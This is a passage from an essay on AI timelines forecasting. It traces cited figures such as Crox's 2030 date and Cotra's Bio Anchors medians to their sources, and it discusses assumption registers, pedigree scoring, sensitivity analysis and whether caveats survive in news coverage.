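Independent forecasts would have an average with variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that would be equally informative:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Number of forecasts | No correlation | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

If six forecasts each had a typical error of three years, their average would have an error of about 1.2 years if they were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would be 2.7 years, hardly better than a single forecast. Nobody has measured the correlation among these forecasters, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but even at 0.5, going from six forecasts to a hundred would reduce the error very little. A comparable assessment of another AI company would probably help more, because its data could show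 whether the speed-up is particular to Anthropic.

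## Tracing a number to its origin and citing it accurately

To find out whether two forecasts share an input, a reader has to follow the number back to the person who chose it. The same search shows whether that person measured the number, judged it or put it in so that the model would run. It takes six steps:

1. Follow the links or references until you reach someone who produced the number instead of repeating it.
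2. Find the number in that person's text and, if the model is public, in the spreadsheet or code.
3. Decide whether it is a measured quantity, a judgement estimate, a placeholder or a structural assumption, by asking which observations would have changed it.
4. Read what the author wrote about their confidence in it, including the footnotes.
5. Check which version of the model produced it, with whose settings and on what date.
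6. Look for later corrections, which often appear in comments or follow-up posts.

### A date of 2030

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that when John Crox recalculated Davidson's takeoff model "with Epoch's numbers", it gave 2030 as the date for AGI. A reader would conclude that better data on computation and algorithms had moved the date by ten years or more.

The first source is the post that Alexander cites, Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Its opening summary also gives 2030, so a quick check would seem to confirm the claim. But Crox made two changes to the model. He replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's more recent figures and lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. He made the second change because he thought the AI systems of 2024 could already automate a small part of AI research. He gives the effect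 of each change further down in the post.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth figures only | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Epoch AI's growth figures alone therefore give a date of late 2034. Crox attributes about half of the total change to them, which is right if they go into the model first. If the lower requirement goes in first, the growth figures bring the date forward by only three or four more years, about a third of the total. The two changes interact, so neither share is more correct than the other.

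The 2030 date is the mean that Crox reports for three scenarios, which he built by changing several inputs at once. It is not one of the four dates.

| Scenario | AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | Orders of magnitude from 1% to full automation | Yearly growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | Continues at current rates | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Slows gradually, to about 2.5-fold for computation and 2.25-fold for algorithms | 2027–28 |
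| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Slows to 1.5-fold for computation, with algorithms also at 1.5-fold | 2035 |

A simple average of these dates is about 2029.5, which is probably where the 2030 came from. The conservative scenario assumes much slower growth than Epoch AI had measured, so the average partly reflects doubts about whether Epoch AI's trends will continue. Crox calculated the scenarios in separate spreadsheets because the interactive model did not allow fine adjustments. They leave out most of the feedback from AI speeding up research, so he added it by hand for the last year or so before full automation. He called the scenarios "highly speculative" and described them as sketches.

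The milestone needs checking too. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy defines AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Crox's "full economic automation" also covers physical tasks, and means that AI could do any work people were paid for in 2020, at a competitive price and after no more than a year of preparation. A reader might wrongly picture an economy that already runs without human workers, but the definition doesn't require companies to have adopted the AI. The two milestones fall close together in the model, so Alexander's use of "AGI" changes the date little.

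Alexander's broader argument still holds. He was explaining why Bio Anchors' date now looks too late, and faster growth alone makes Davidson's date more than five years earlier. But his sentence is wrong about what the remaining years depend on.

### The guess behind the other years

Crox wrote that companies could use late-2024 systems, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to automate around 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. He called this "hard to ground empirically" and used 2.5% as his central estimate.

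Crox did have some evidence. METR had found that the best AI systems scored about as well as human researchers on a set of research engineering tasks when both had roughly four hours. Epoch AI had interviewed AI researchers, who disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work but expected software engineering to account for most of the automation in the short term. Crox also considered what researchers might pay. The model weights tasks by their economic value, so automating 1% of the work of someone who earns $500,000 a year should be worth roughly $500 a month. He thought $500 was plausible but probably too low. By the same reasoning, automating 2.5% would be worth about $1,250 a month.

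The 2.5% is an estimate based on judgement. Crox would presumably have chosen a lower number if the test results had been much worse, but no calculation converts four hours of research engineering into 2.5% of research tasks.

To convert this share into a compute requirement, Crox estimated that the leading systems of 2024 had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. He then used Davidson's estimate that full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute than 1% automation. Starting from 2.5%, he arrived at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, which is 5.3 orders of magnitude above the 2024 systems.

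In Davidson's code, with his best-guess settings, the six orders of magnitude separate full automation from 0%, not from 1% as in this description. Crox explains in a footnote that he moved the starting point to 1.25% for convenience, because it doubles to 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The difference is small, but someone who read only the main text would not know that the six orders of magnitude cover different ranges in the two places.

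Crox described his results as "somewhat robust" to the share of research that AI could already automate, and within his range this is fair. He estimated that if 2024 systems could automate only 1%, the requirement would be about 5 × 10^32 FLOP, or 2.5 times as high. At 12-fold yearly growth, developers would make up that difference in four or five months. He warned that a value outside the range, such as 0.25% or 15%, would change the forecast substantially.

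The method matters more than the percentage. By treating present automation as evidence about the requirement, Crox lowered that requirement by almost four orders of magnitude. Using the same method with 1% gives nearly the same date, but a reader who thinks that automating the easiest tasks reveals little about the hardest ones has no reason to move from late 2034 to late 2028. The scenarios can't settle this, because each changes the percentage, the gap and the growth rate together.

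### Two sets of growth figures

Crox writes that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in Davidson's model. Alexander cites Crox but gives 10.7 and 3.6.

| | Crox | Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Growth assumed in the earlier forecasts | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Growth according to later data | 12 | 10.7 |
| Part of the later figure due to computation | About 4 | 3.6 |
| Part of the later figure due to algorithms | About 3 | 3.0 |
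| Years per order of magnitude, as assumed | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Years per order of magnitude, later data | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Crox's 2.5 describes the settings of Davidson's interactive model, and his footnotes contain enough to reconstruct most of it. World output grows 3% a year, the share of it spent on computation grows 19%, and the share of that computation used for training grows about 55%. Together these give

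1.03 × 1.19 × 1.55 ≈ 1.9

Software inputs grow 18% a year, and each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of performance, which gives

1.18^1.25 ≈ 1.23

The product is about 2.3. Population growth and slow improvements in hardware, which this calculation omits, would bring it closer to 2.5.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 is the growth that Cotra and Davidson both expected. He puts their algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, so computation must account for the remaining 2.8-fold growth. The corresponding figure for Crox is about 2.0. Most of the disagreement about the old forecasts therefore concerns spending and hardware, even though Alexander's essay is mainly about algorithms.

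For the later data, both writers put algorithmic improvement at about threefold a year. Crox multiplied this by Epoch AI's direct estimate that the computation used in training runs was growing 4-fold to 5-fold a year. Alexander multiplied it by separate figures for spending, the price of computation and the length of training runs. Crox noticed that Epoch AI's figures for spending, which grew 2.6-fold a year, and hardware, which improved 35% a year, multiply to only 3.5-fold, less than its total of 4.6-fold. This mismatch probably explains why Alexander's figure is lower.

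Using 10.7 instead of 12 adds only about two weeks to the time each order of magnitude takes, while using 2.5 instead of 3.6 for the old forecasts adds more than eight months. A writer can safely use either pair, but comparing 3.6 with 12 mixes two methods.

### Corrections published elsewhere

The phrase "Epoch's numbers" also needs a date. Crox used the numbers available in early 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improved threefold a year. Epoch's later estimate for software is about tenfold. Someone who repeats Alexander's phrase without a date in late 2026 could seem to be saying that Crox used the later estimate.

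Crox's central scenario has companies training the leading systems of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, which he had called well within their budgets. In the comments under his post, he later conceded that the data centres would very likely cost more. He noted that by Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4.5 cost $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on computation in 2024. If a single training run takes only about 5% of a company's computing budget, the forecast might still hold, but the scenario no longer shows that companies could afford the training.

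Alexander also published an addition to his essay elsewhere, so someone who returned only to the original might miss it. In *Open Thread 422*, a regular post of announcements, he passed on a criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, of how Cotra had compared AI with the brain. Cotra had drawn on comparisons between technology and nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they provided little information about the algorithms of 2020. Alexander found this interesting enough to ask whether everyone had missed it.

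The criticism also quotes Cotra's estimate that technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, but her final model used one order of magnitude. The 2.5 is probably an intermediate result, because she combined two methods, one comparing technology with nature and the other comparing existing AI systems with animals.

### Three medians for Bio Anchors

Writers have given the median date in Cotra's 2020 report as 2050, 2052 or 2053. Alexander has used two of these, 2052 in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and 2053 in his 2026 essay. Epoch AI gives 2052 and a 47% probability by 2050.

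A commenter on *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* checked Cotra's spreadsheet and found 2053. Cotra rounded this to 2050 in her report and gave that as her median, so a writer citing her forecast should use 2050. The other dates taken from the spreadsheet are more precise, but she did not claim that precision.

The spreadsheet lists probabilities by year, so people can report different years when a threshold falls between two of them. For example, the model gives 9.13% by 2031 and 10.64% by 2032. Alexander and Epoch AI both reported 2031 for the 10% threshold, while someone looking for the first year above 10% would report 2032. The same choice probably explains the difference between 2052 and 2053.

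Anyone who opens the spreadsheet to check these dates may find none of them. Alexander warned in 2022 that the default version does not show Cotra's results until the user fills in a table. The reader therefore needs the right settings as well as the file.

Other versions have also circulated. Karnofsky's table of forecasts gave about a 50% chance by 2055, which the commenter attributed to rounding. An AI-generated abstract on a bibliography page for Cotra's report gives a median of 2052 "with a range from 2036 to 2100". Those appear to be two of the years for which she gave probabilities (18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100), so the range would cover only 62% of her distribution. The abstract also refers to Cotra as both "she" and "his", so it seems unlikely that anyone checked it carefully.

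The three-year difference between 2050 and 2053 is small compared with Cotra's uncertainty, since she considered medians from about 2040 to about 2090 plausible. It matters more when someone subtracts one date from another. Alexander writes that Davidson's model moved the median from 2053 to 2043, a change of ten years. Starting from Cotra's published 2050, the change would be seven years.

The year 2040 can also cause confusion. In 2020 it was the earliest median Cotra considered plausible, but in her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) it became her actual median. The table in the red-teaming post originally had 2040 and 2090 the wrong way round, and was corrected after the same commenter pointed this out. A writer who copied the first version would have reversed Cotra's meaning.

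All these dates are for when a developer could afford the training, which may be earlier than when anyone completes it. Karnofsky told lay readers that they could "roughly" read Cotra's chart as the probability that someone has developed transformative AI by each year, and referred them to the report for details. Cotra's later revision is easy to find because one copy of *Draft report on AI timelines* lists well over a hundred posts and comments that link to it, including that revision.

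### What a citing sentence needs

Writers who quote a forecasting input should state who chose the number, what kind of input it is, which version it comes from, what it is conditional on and how wide the range is. Each of the three faulty sentences in this table leaves out several of these details.

| Faulty sentence | Better version |
|---|---|
| With Epoch AI's data, Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. | In February 2025, Crox calculated that Epoch AI's growth figures would move Davidson's date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. When he also assumed that 2024 systems could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, his own rough estimate, the date became late 2028. His scenarios ranged from 2026 to 2035. |
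| Bio Anchors found that transformative AI will arrive in 2053. | In her 2020 draft, Cotra estimated an even chance that training transformative AI would be affordable by about 2050, and considered medians from 2040 to 2090 plausible. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040. |
| Research shows that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. | In the April 2025 version of their model, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that, if growth is superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They used a single value without specific evidence for it, and the successor model has a median of 8%. |

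The better versions are about three to five times as long, which is too long for a headline or a slide. A writer with room for only a few extra words should first choose an accurate verb. "Assumed", "guessed", "estimated" and "measured" are each a single word, like "found", and they show readers what kind of number follows. The author's name and the year come next, because readers can use them to find everything else.

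A placeholder often has no range. In that case, the writer should say that the modeller used a single value, and should not invent an interval or borrow one from another input. When a range does exist, the writer should label it accurately. Crox's range of 2026 to 2035, for example, spans three scenarios, and he did not assign a probability to it.

Someone who has read only Alexander should cite Alexander's account of Crox. This secondary citation is honest because it shows readers that the writer has not checked the original. Citing Crox alone would suggest that the writer had read the post and confirmed the claim.

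### Checking citations with software

Software can do part of this work. A simple program can check whether a cited work exists, and a language model can check whether the work contains the claim. Alexander's sentence would pass both checks, because Crox's post exists and gives a date of 2030. To catch the error, the model would have to detect that the phrase "with Epoch's numbers" leaves out one of the two changes. All three medians for Bio Anchors would also pass if the checker accepted any published source that contained the number.

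Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models often drop such qualifications when they write summaries and reports, as did Singha Roy and colleagues. Checking someone else's citation is a different task, but these results are still a reason not to rely on a model's simple yes or no.

It is better to ask for evidence that qualifies a claim as well as evidence that supports it, as Singha Roy and colleagues did. A person checking Alexander's claim could ask a model to list every date in Crox's post with the assumptions behind it. The list would include the late 2034 result as well as the 2030 date.

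An automated check helps more with some kinds of error than with others. Suppose an editor has 1,000 citations and 16.9% are wrong, the rate Baethge and Jergas estimated for medicine. The table compares a checker that catches 90% of the errors with one that catches 30%, as might happen if most errors were missing caveats. Both wrongly flag 10% of the correct citations. The detection and false-alarm rates are invented.

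| | Catches 90% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations flagged | 152 | 51 |
| Correct citations flagged | 83 | 83 |
| Wrong citations that pass | 17 | 118 |
| Share of passing citations that are wrong | 2% | 14% |

A pass from the better checker is good evidence that a citation is accurate, but a pass from the weaker one is very little evidence, since 14% of the citations it passes are wrong, compared with 17% before the check. More than a third of the better checker's flags are false alarms, so a person still has to look at each flagged citation before changing it.

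If a person needs ten minutes per citation, checking all 1,000 takes 167 hours. Checking only the 235 that the better checker flags takes 39 hours. The saving is large, but useful only if the checker can detect the errors that matter to the editor.

Ten minutes may be too little for a full trace. Crox's post is roughly 8,000 words with its footnotes and takes about half an hour to read, and Cotra's report is 169 pages. But a reader often doesn't need the whole text. An author who revises a number usually mentions the old value, so searching Crox's post for "2040" soon leads to the sentence about late 2034. Classifying the 2.5% takes longer, because the reader has to find the reasons for it and judge how well they support it. Someone with time for only one or two full traces should choose the numbers that would change the argument if they were wrong.

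## Recording assumptions and testing how much they matter

Forecasters can record where each input came from, which spares readers most of the search for its source. They can also calculate how much each input affects the result, which outsiders can rarely do without the code. Both practices are older than AI forecasting, so most of the evidence about whether they work comes from government, environmental research and health news.

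### A register of assumptions

An assumptions register, or assumptions log, has one row for each assumption in a model. The UK Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025) says that government analysts should use it to describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. The guide uses "should" to mean that analysts must comply or explain why they haven't.

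The table below fills in a row for one input to the timelines model that Thomas Kwa described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The input measures how hard it is to turn better AI into more automation, and Kwa gave it a range of 1.5 to 4.2. Raising e (about 2.72) to the power of the input gives the factor by which effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from automating 50% of AI research tasks to automating 73%.

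| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute |
| Value in the model | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Kind | Judgement estimate |
| Source | Kwa, from other timelines models and "asking around"; David Rein favoured 2.1 to 4.2 |
| Confidence | Low; Kwa called his inputs "basically educated guesses" |
| Effect on the result | One of the two largest; only values above 3.6 move the median date for 99% automation into 2036 |
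| Date | February 2026 |
| Signed off by | No name given |
| Review | When a new study measures how much AI speeds up researchers |

Kwa published everything in this table except the classification and the review entry, but it is spread across several parts of his post. The review entry follows the AQuA Book's advice to consider a "sunset date", after which nobody should use an analysis or its data without checking them again. Few AI forecasts have one, although people still quote numbers from 2020.

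At 15 minutes a row, writing a register would take two hours for Kwa's eight inputs and more than eight hours for the AI Futures Model's 33. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on his whole project. The AQuA Book sensibly tells analysts to match the effort to the risk, but a blogger can't know in advance whether newspapers will quote a post.

### What happened in the UK government

The UK's experience suggests that publishing a standard does not ensure people follow it. In 2012, modelling errors contributed to the collapse of a competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The government reviewed its models and published the first AQuA Book in 2015. In an accompanying progress report, it predicted that systematic quality assurance would "soon become embedded in all organisations as the norm".

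The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) described 12 case studies in four departments. Some models were well documented, but others had no assumptions log. At the Department for Work and Pensions, the records had gaps, so the basis for assumptions about how long staff took to complete tasks was not always clear. In a separate sample of 75 important models, the auditors found no public information about 45.

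The auditors did not judge whether individual models were sound, so their work can't show that models with a log were more accurate. It gives better evidence for independent checking. In one department's accounts, they found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models. Colleagues on the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations, but there had been no independent review. Officials also told the auditors that missing documentation made independent reviews harder, which may be the best practical argument for a register. titotal could examine the AI 2027 model closely because its authors had published the code.

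### Scoring the evidence behind a number

Modellers may disagree about whether the same evidence warrants "low" or "moderate" confidence, so a register is more useful if all its contributors score evidence in the same way. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerry Ravetz proposed a system for doing this in 1990 called NUSAP, short for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The numeral is the number itself, and spread is its range. Assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a set of scores for how it was produced.

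The pedigree scores run from 0 to 4. The table shows two of the levels that van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues used in *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, and scores for two inputs. Experts scored the first input, the solvent content of paint imported into the Netherlands. The second column of scores is an illustration that applies the same criteria to the rate of algorithmic progress in image classifiers as an input to Bio Anchors.

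| Criterion | What earns a 4 | What earns a 1 | Imported paint | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | An exact measure of what the model needs | A weakly correlated quantity | 1 | 1 |
| Empirical basis | A large sample of direct measurements | An educated guess | 2 | 3 |
| Method | The best available practice | A preliminary method of unknown reliability | 1.5 | 3 |
| Validation | Comparison with independent measurements of the same variable | Weak or indirect validation | 0 | 1 |
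| Strength (average divided by 4) | 1 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

The image-classifier rate scores well for its data and method, because Hernandez and Brown measured real systems. It scores badly as a proxy, because progress on an old image test may be weak evidence about transformative AI. The average of 0.5 hides this weakness, which was the one that mattered, so a modeller should publish the separate scores. The scoring is also easier in hindsight, and in 2020 a reasonable expert might have given the proxy a 2 or a 3.

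For structural assumptions, van der Sluijs and colleagues instead asked experts to judge whether their peers would make the same assumption, how many alternatives there were, and whether a shortage of time or money had affected the choice. The experts also judged how much the choice depended on the analyst's own views and interests. Modellers who applied that last criterion to AI forecasts would have to consider whether they had picked a curve because it gave the date they expected.

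Scoring takes a lot of work. At a workshop on an energy model with about 300 variables, the organisers limited the scoring to 39 parameters in 18 groups, even with 19 experts attending. In *Combining Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model‐Based Environmental Assessment*, Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005) concluded from four case studies that the scoring system works for both simple and complex models. The case studies were demonstrations by people who had helped develop the system. They show that experts can produce the scores, but not that scoring makes readers less likely to misuse the numbers.

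### Standard wording

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines the words its authors use for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors separately grade their confidence, from very low to very high, based on how good and how consistent the evidence is. An AI forecaster could report a 70% probability and use the confidence scale to show that little evidence supports it.

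Readers can misread probability terms even when a report defines them. In a survey across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people took the IPCC's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC had defined. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the gap. Modellers who write that a date is "likely" should therefore include the probability.

Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 guide for Open Philanthropy, "Reasoning Transparency", advises writers to open with a summary that links to the details. It also asks them to indicate which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it. The guide has no scores or fixed vocabulary. Cotra and Carlsmith both worked at Open Philanthropy, and the guide encourages frank remarks like theirs about weak inputs.

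### Varying the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how the output changes. It shows which weak inputs deserve attention. The simplest method is to vary one at a time. Suppose that the gap in effective compute to a human-level system is either 8 or 12 orders of magnitude, that effective compute grows by either 1 or 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and that all four combinations are equally likely. Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives the wait in years.

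| | Growth of 1 order a year | Growth of 0.5 orders a year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 8 orders | 8 years | 16 years | 12 years |
| Gap of 12 orders | 12 years | 24 years | 18 years |
| Average | 10 years | 20 years | 15 years |

The larger gap adds four years if growth is fast and eight if it is slow, so how important the gap appears depends on the growth rate the modeller happened to choose.

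The first-order index avoids this problem by averaging over the other inputs:

Var(E[Y|X]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here Y is the output, X is the input under study, and E[Y|X] is the average output for a given value of X. Var is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the inputs are independent, the index is the share of the output's variance that a modeller could expect to remove by learning the true value of X.

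The four waits differ from their mean of 15 years by 7, 3, 1 and 9 years, so the total variance is (49 + 9 + 1 + 81)/4 = 35. The averages for the two growth rates are 10 and 20 years, each five years from the mean, which gives a variance of 25 and an index of 25/35, or 71%. The averages for the two gaps are 12 and 18 years, each three years from the mean, which gives an index of 9/35, or 26%. The remaining 3% comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Because the growth rate accounts for most of the variance, a modeller with a spare week should use it to refine that estimate.

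Now suppose the modeller fixes the growth rate at its slower value. The wait is then either 16 or 24 years, the variance falls from 35 to 16, and the gap's index rises to 100%. The growth rate's index is zero, although the growth rate was the more important input. The forecast loses its two earliest dates and looks more certain.

In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn called Bio Anchors overconfident because it treated core variables, such as algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of computing prices, as "static singular values". He thought they should have been distributions that change over time. Alexander quotes this criticism in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, which Alexander considers a sensitivity analysis "in spirit", but he thinks a formal one might have identified the variables Hobbhahn named as crucial and given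 very early dates more probability.

Alexander is probably right about the first point, but the second depends on the ranges tested. Cotra's sources suggested that the computation needed for a given result halved every 13 to 36 months. With computation growing 2.8-fold a year, as she roughly assumed, those rates would close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude in about 17 to 22 years. An analysis over that range would have shown that the input could move the date by about five years. But it would have left out the yearly tripling of efficiency that later data suggested, which would close the gap in about 13 years. Modellers can use sensitivity analysis to find inputs that need more research, but they have to get the missing evidence elsewhere.

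The results are more useful alongside pedigree scores, which rate the strength of the evidence for each input. For Dutch solvent emissions from paint, van der Sluijs and colleagues calculated a 95% range of only ±15% around 52,000 tonnes. They then plotted each input's contribution to the variance against its pedigree score. The assumed solvent content of imported paint was the most problematic input because it had weak evidence and a large effect on the variance. A reader who saw only the ±15% range would not have known how much the result depended on that assumption.

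Forecasters have since done more of this testing. Epoch AI included an analysis of parameter importance on the website for Davidson's takeoff model, but called the analysis "superficial". Kwa plotted the median date in his model against each input. The date depended most on how hard automation is and on how quickly software improvements become harder to find. The relative importance of labour and computation made little difference, because both were growing fast.

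### What sensitivity analysis misses

An input that is held fixed always has a sensitivity index of zero. The original AI 2027 simulations fixed each doubling at 10% shorter than the one before, so an analysis of their output would have found that this assumption contributed nothing to the spread of results.

Structural assumptions are harder to test. Van der Sluijs and colleagues noted that varying an assumption "often requires construction of a new model". When they studied a forecast of the growing season, they instead asked experts to estimate how much each assumption mattered. Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that training data for some crucial tasks might be extremely hard to get, or that a breakthrough inspired by neuroscience might make huge training runs unnecessary. Neither possibility was in the Bio Anchors model, so changing its inputs couldn't show how much either would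 matter.

A model's structure can matter more than new data. AI Futures Project reported that between April and December 2025, improvements to its model changed its views more than all the new evidence it saw about AI. A sensitivity analysis of the April model could not have shown most of that change in advance.

Kwa tested the structure of the AI Futures Model by building a simpler alternative. He found the original hard to understand and thought it depended too much on the trend in time horizons.

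| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 33 | 8 |
| Measure of progress | Time horizon, which can grow superexponentially | Software efficiency, growing 5-fold a year in January 2026 |
| Limit of automation | AI can automate all coding; the curve levels off at 105% by default | AI approaches 100% of research work but never reaches it |
| Skill at choosing research directions | Modelled separately | Not modelled separately |
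| Period covered | Up to superintelligence | Up to the automation of AI research |

In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks, the same number of people can put 1/(1 − f) times as much labour into each remaining task. The multiplier is 2 when AI can do half the tasks and 100 when it can do 99%. The share itself follows an S-shaped curve:

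f = 1 ÷ (1 + (H/E)^v)

E is effective compute, H is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and 1/v is the input in the register above. Going from 50% to 99% of tasks requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa assumes that software improves 5-fold a year and computation grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the step would take 2.7 years with 1/v at 1.5 and 7.5 years with 1/v at 4.2. The rate changes in the full model, but this calculation shows why the timing depends so much on a guess for 1/v.

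Kwa's median for 99% automation was 2032, and he concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". He had removed superexponential growth and still got an early date, which is useful evidence about the model's structure. His result is weaker evidence about the inputs, because he took many of them from other timelines models.

A model with fewer inputs also has fewer guesses to document. Kwa's version has no equivalent of the 105% ceiling, which he called "somewhat arbitrary". But leaving out an input often amounts to fixing its value. Excluding superexponential growth has the same effect as setting the reduction in each successive doubling time to zero, and a reader of the shorter list might not notice this choice. Kwa avoided this problem by listing the differences between the models and labelling three of his assumptions as deliberately conservative.

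He also expected direct estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers to be more precise than estimates based on time horizons. That remains doubtful as long as many of the direct estimates come from workers' own reports.

Even a short, careful post can contain inconsistencies. Kwa gives the median as late 2032 in the introduction and mid-2032 later. He puts the upper end of the software efficiency gain by 2035 at 10 million in one place and 100 million in another. A register that listed outputs as well as inputs would probably have exposed both discrepancies.

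### Whether caveats survive

Documentation helps the people who read it, but most people learn about a forecast from someone else. Health researchers have tested whether a caveat in a press release reaches the news. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 312 press releases to four groups. They left 89 as controls. For 64, they proposed matching the headline and main claims to the strength of the evidence. For 79, they proposed stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect, and for the remaining 80, they proposed both.

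*Claims of causality in health news*, the report on the trial, makes two comparisons. In the first, which sorts the press releases by their final text, 20% of news stories included a causal statement or caveat if the release had one, and almost none did otherwise. The second compares the groups as randomised and finds no clear difference in how often the news included these statements.

The randomised comparison is less prone to bias, but it may understate the effect of a caveat. The researchers could only make suggestions, and press officers had begun adding more caveats on their own, so the groups differed less than planned. The other comparison may overstate the effect, because offices that chose to include a caveat may also have had different studies to publicise or dealt with more careful journalists.

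The 20% figure suggests that journalists rarely add a caveat that the press release lacks, and drop most of those it contains. If the same share survived a second retelling, only 4% of the resulting stories would still have a caveat. But caveats did not reduce the releases' news coverage. The randomised groups received about the same amount, and releases that actually contained a caveat received more than those that didn't. AI forecasts may attract different journalists, but this trial gives modelling groups little reason to leave caveats out of their announcements for fear of losing attention.

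Bio Anchors shows that disclosing an assumption may not draw enough attention to it, even from specialists who read the original. Cotra warned about algorithmic progress, but much of the debate concerned her biological comparisons, perhaps partly because she had flagged so many inputs. Readers who focused on the anchors' weights, which she considered the most subjective part, would have been studying inputs that hardly affected the median.

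A confidence rating for an input is much more useful next to an estimate of how much that input affects the result, which is why the AQuA Book calls for both. Even then, readers who learn that a number is weak may keep using it because they have no better one. For example, nostalgebraist criticised Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress but didn't say what it should have been. A modeller can make the doubt harder to ignore by publishing the result for two or three plausible values of the weakest input that has a large effect. In Bio Anchors, a second date based on faster algorithmic progress would have been harder to overlook than a caveat.

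### The case for publishing rough models

Modelling opens AI Futures Project's reasoning to inspection, and the group has found that it also helps them see which arguments matter most. Their best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that the model conflicted with his sense of where AI was heading, and that he had mostly gone with the model. His timelines became longer as a result, so he wasn't only using the model to justify what he already believed.

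Publication also lets other people find errors, as titotal did, and lets everyone compare predictions with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo made this comparison for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace they had predicted on their quantitative measures. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

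| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A valuation of $500 billion for a leading AI company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

If AI progressed at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence, originally set in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors put it between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They later wrote that data up to July 2026 suggested a pace of about 75%. Without the allowance for slower growth, that pace would put the transition between about August 2027 and the end of 2028.

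Authors who grade their own forecasts make choices that affect the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58% to 66% depending on the method. Averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse indicator. They disclosed both sets of results and a spreadsheet of the predictions, so a critic can calculate a different grade. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up research fell behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting point, so that part of the grade compares one judgement with another.

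The grading also shows how a misleading graph can distort a later test. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario's timing, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had mistakenly published. The forecast therefore looks accurate when judged by the model run and much too fast when judged by the published curve. Neither comparison tests the assumptions about later growth.

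The main worry about publishing a rough model is that people will use its output without the caveats, and a precise-looking date makes this easier. Newspapers misattributed Lifland's settings despite a clear label, and Kwa's post carries a similar risk. Kwa wrote that he did not put much weight on the exact dates because he hadn't thought much about the parameter values, but the post's title contains "99%" and "~2032", and many people will see only the title.

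Withholding the model would prevent this kind of misuse, but the modeller might still express a view about the date, and nobody could check it. The argument for publication is therefore strong for the inputs, the code and any predictions that people can soon check, but much weaker for a single date in a headline. Kwa could have kept all the detail in his post and put "by the early to mid-2030s" in the title, the phrase he used for most of his simulated trajectories.
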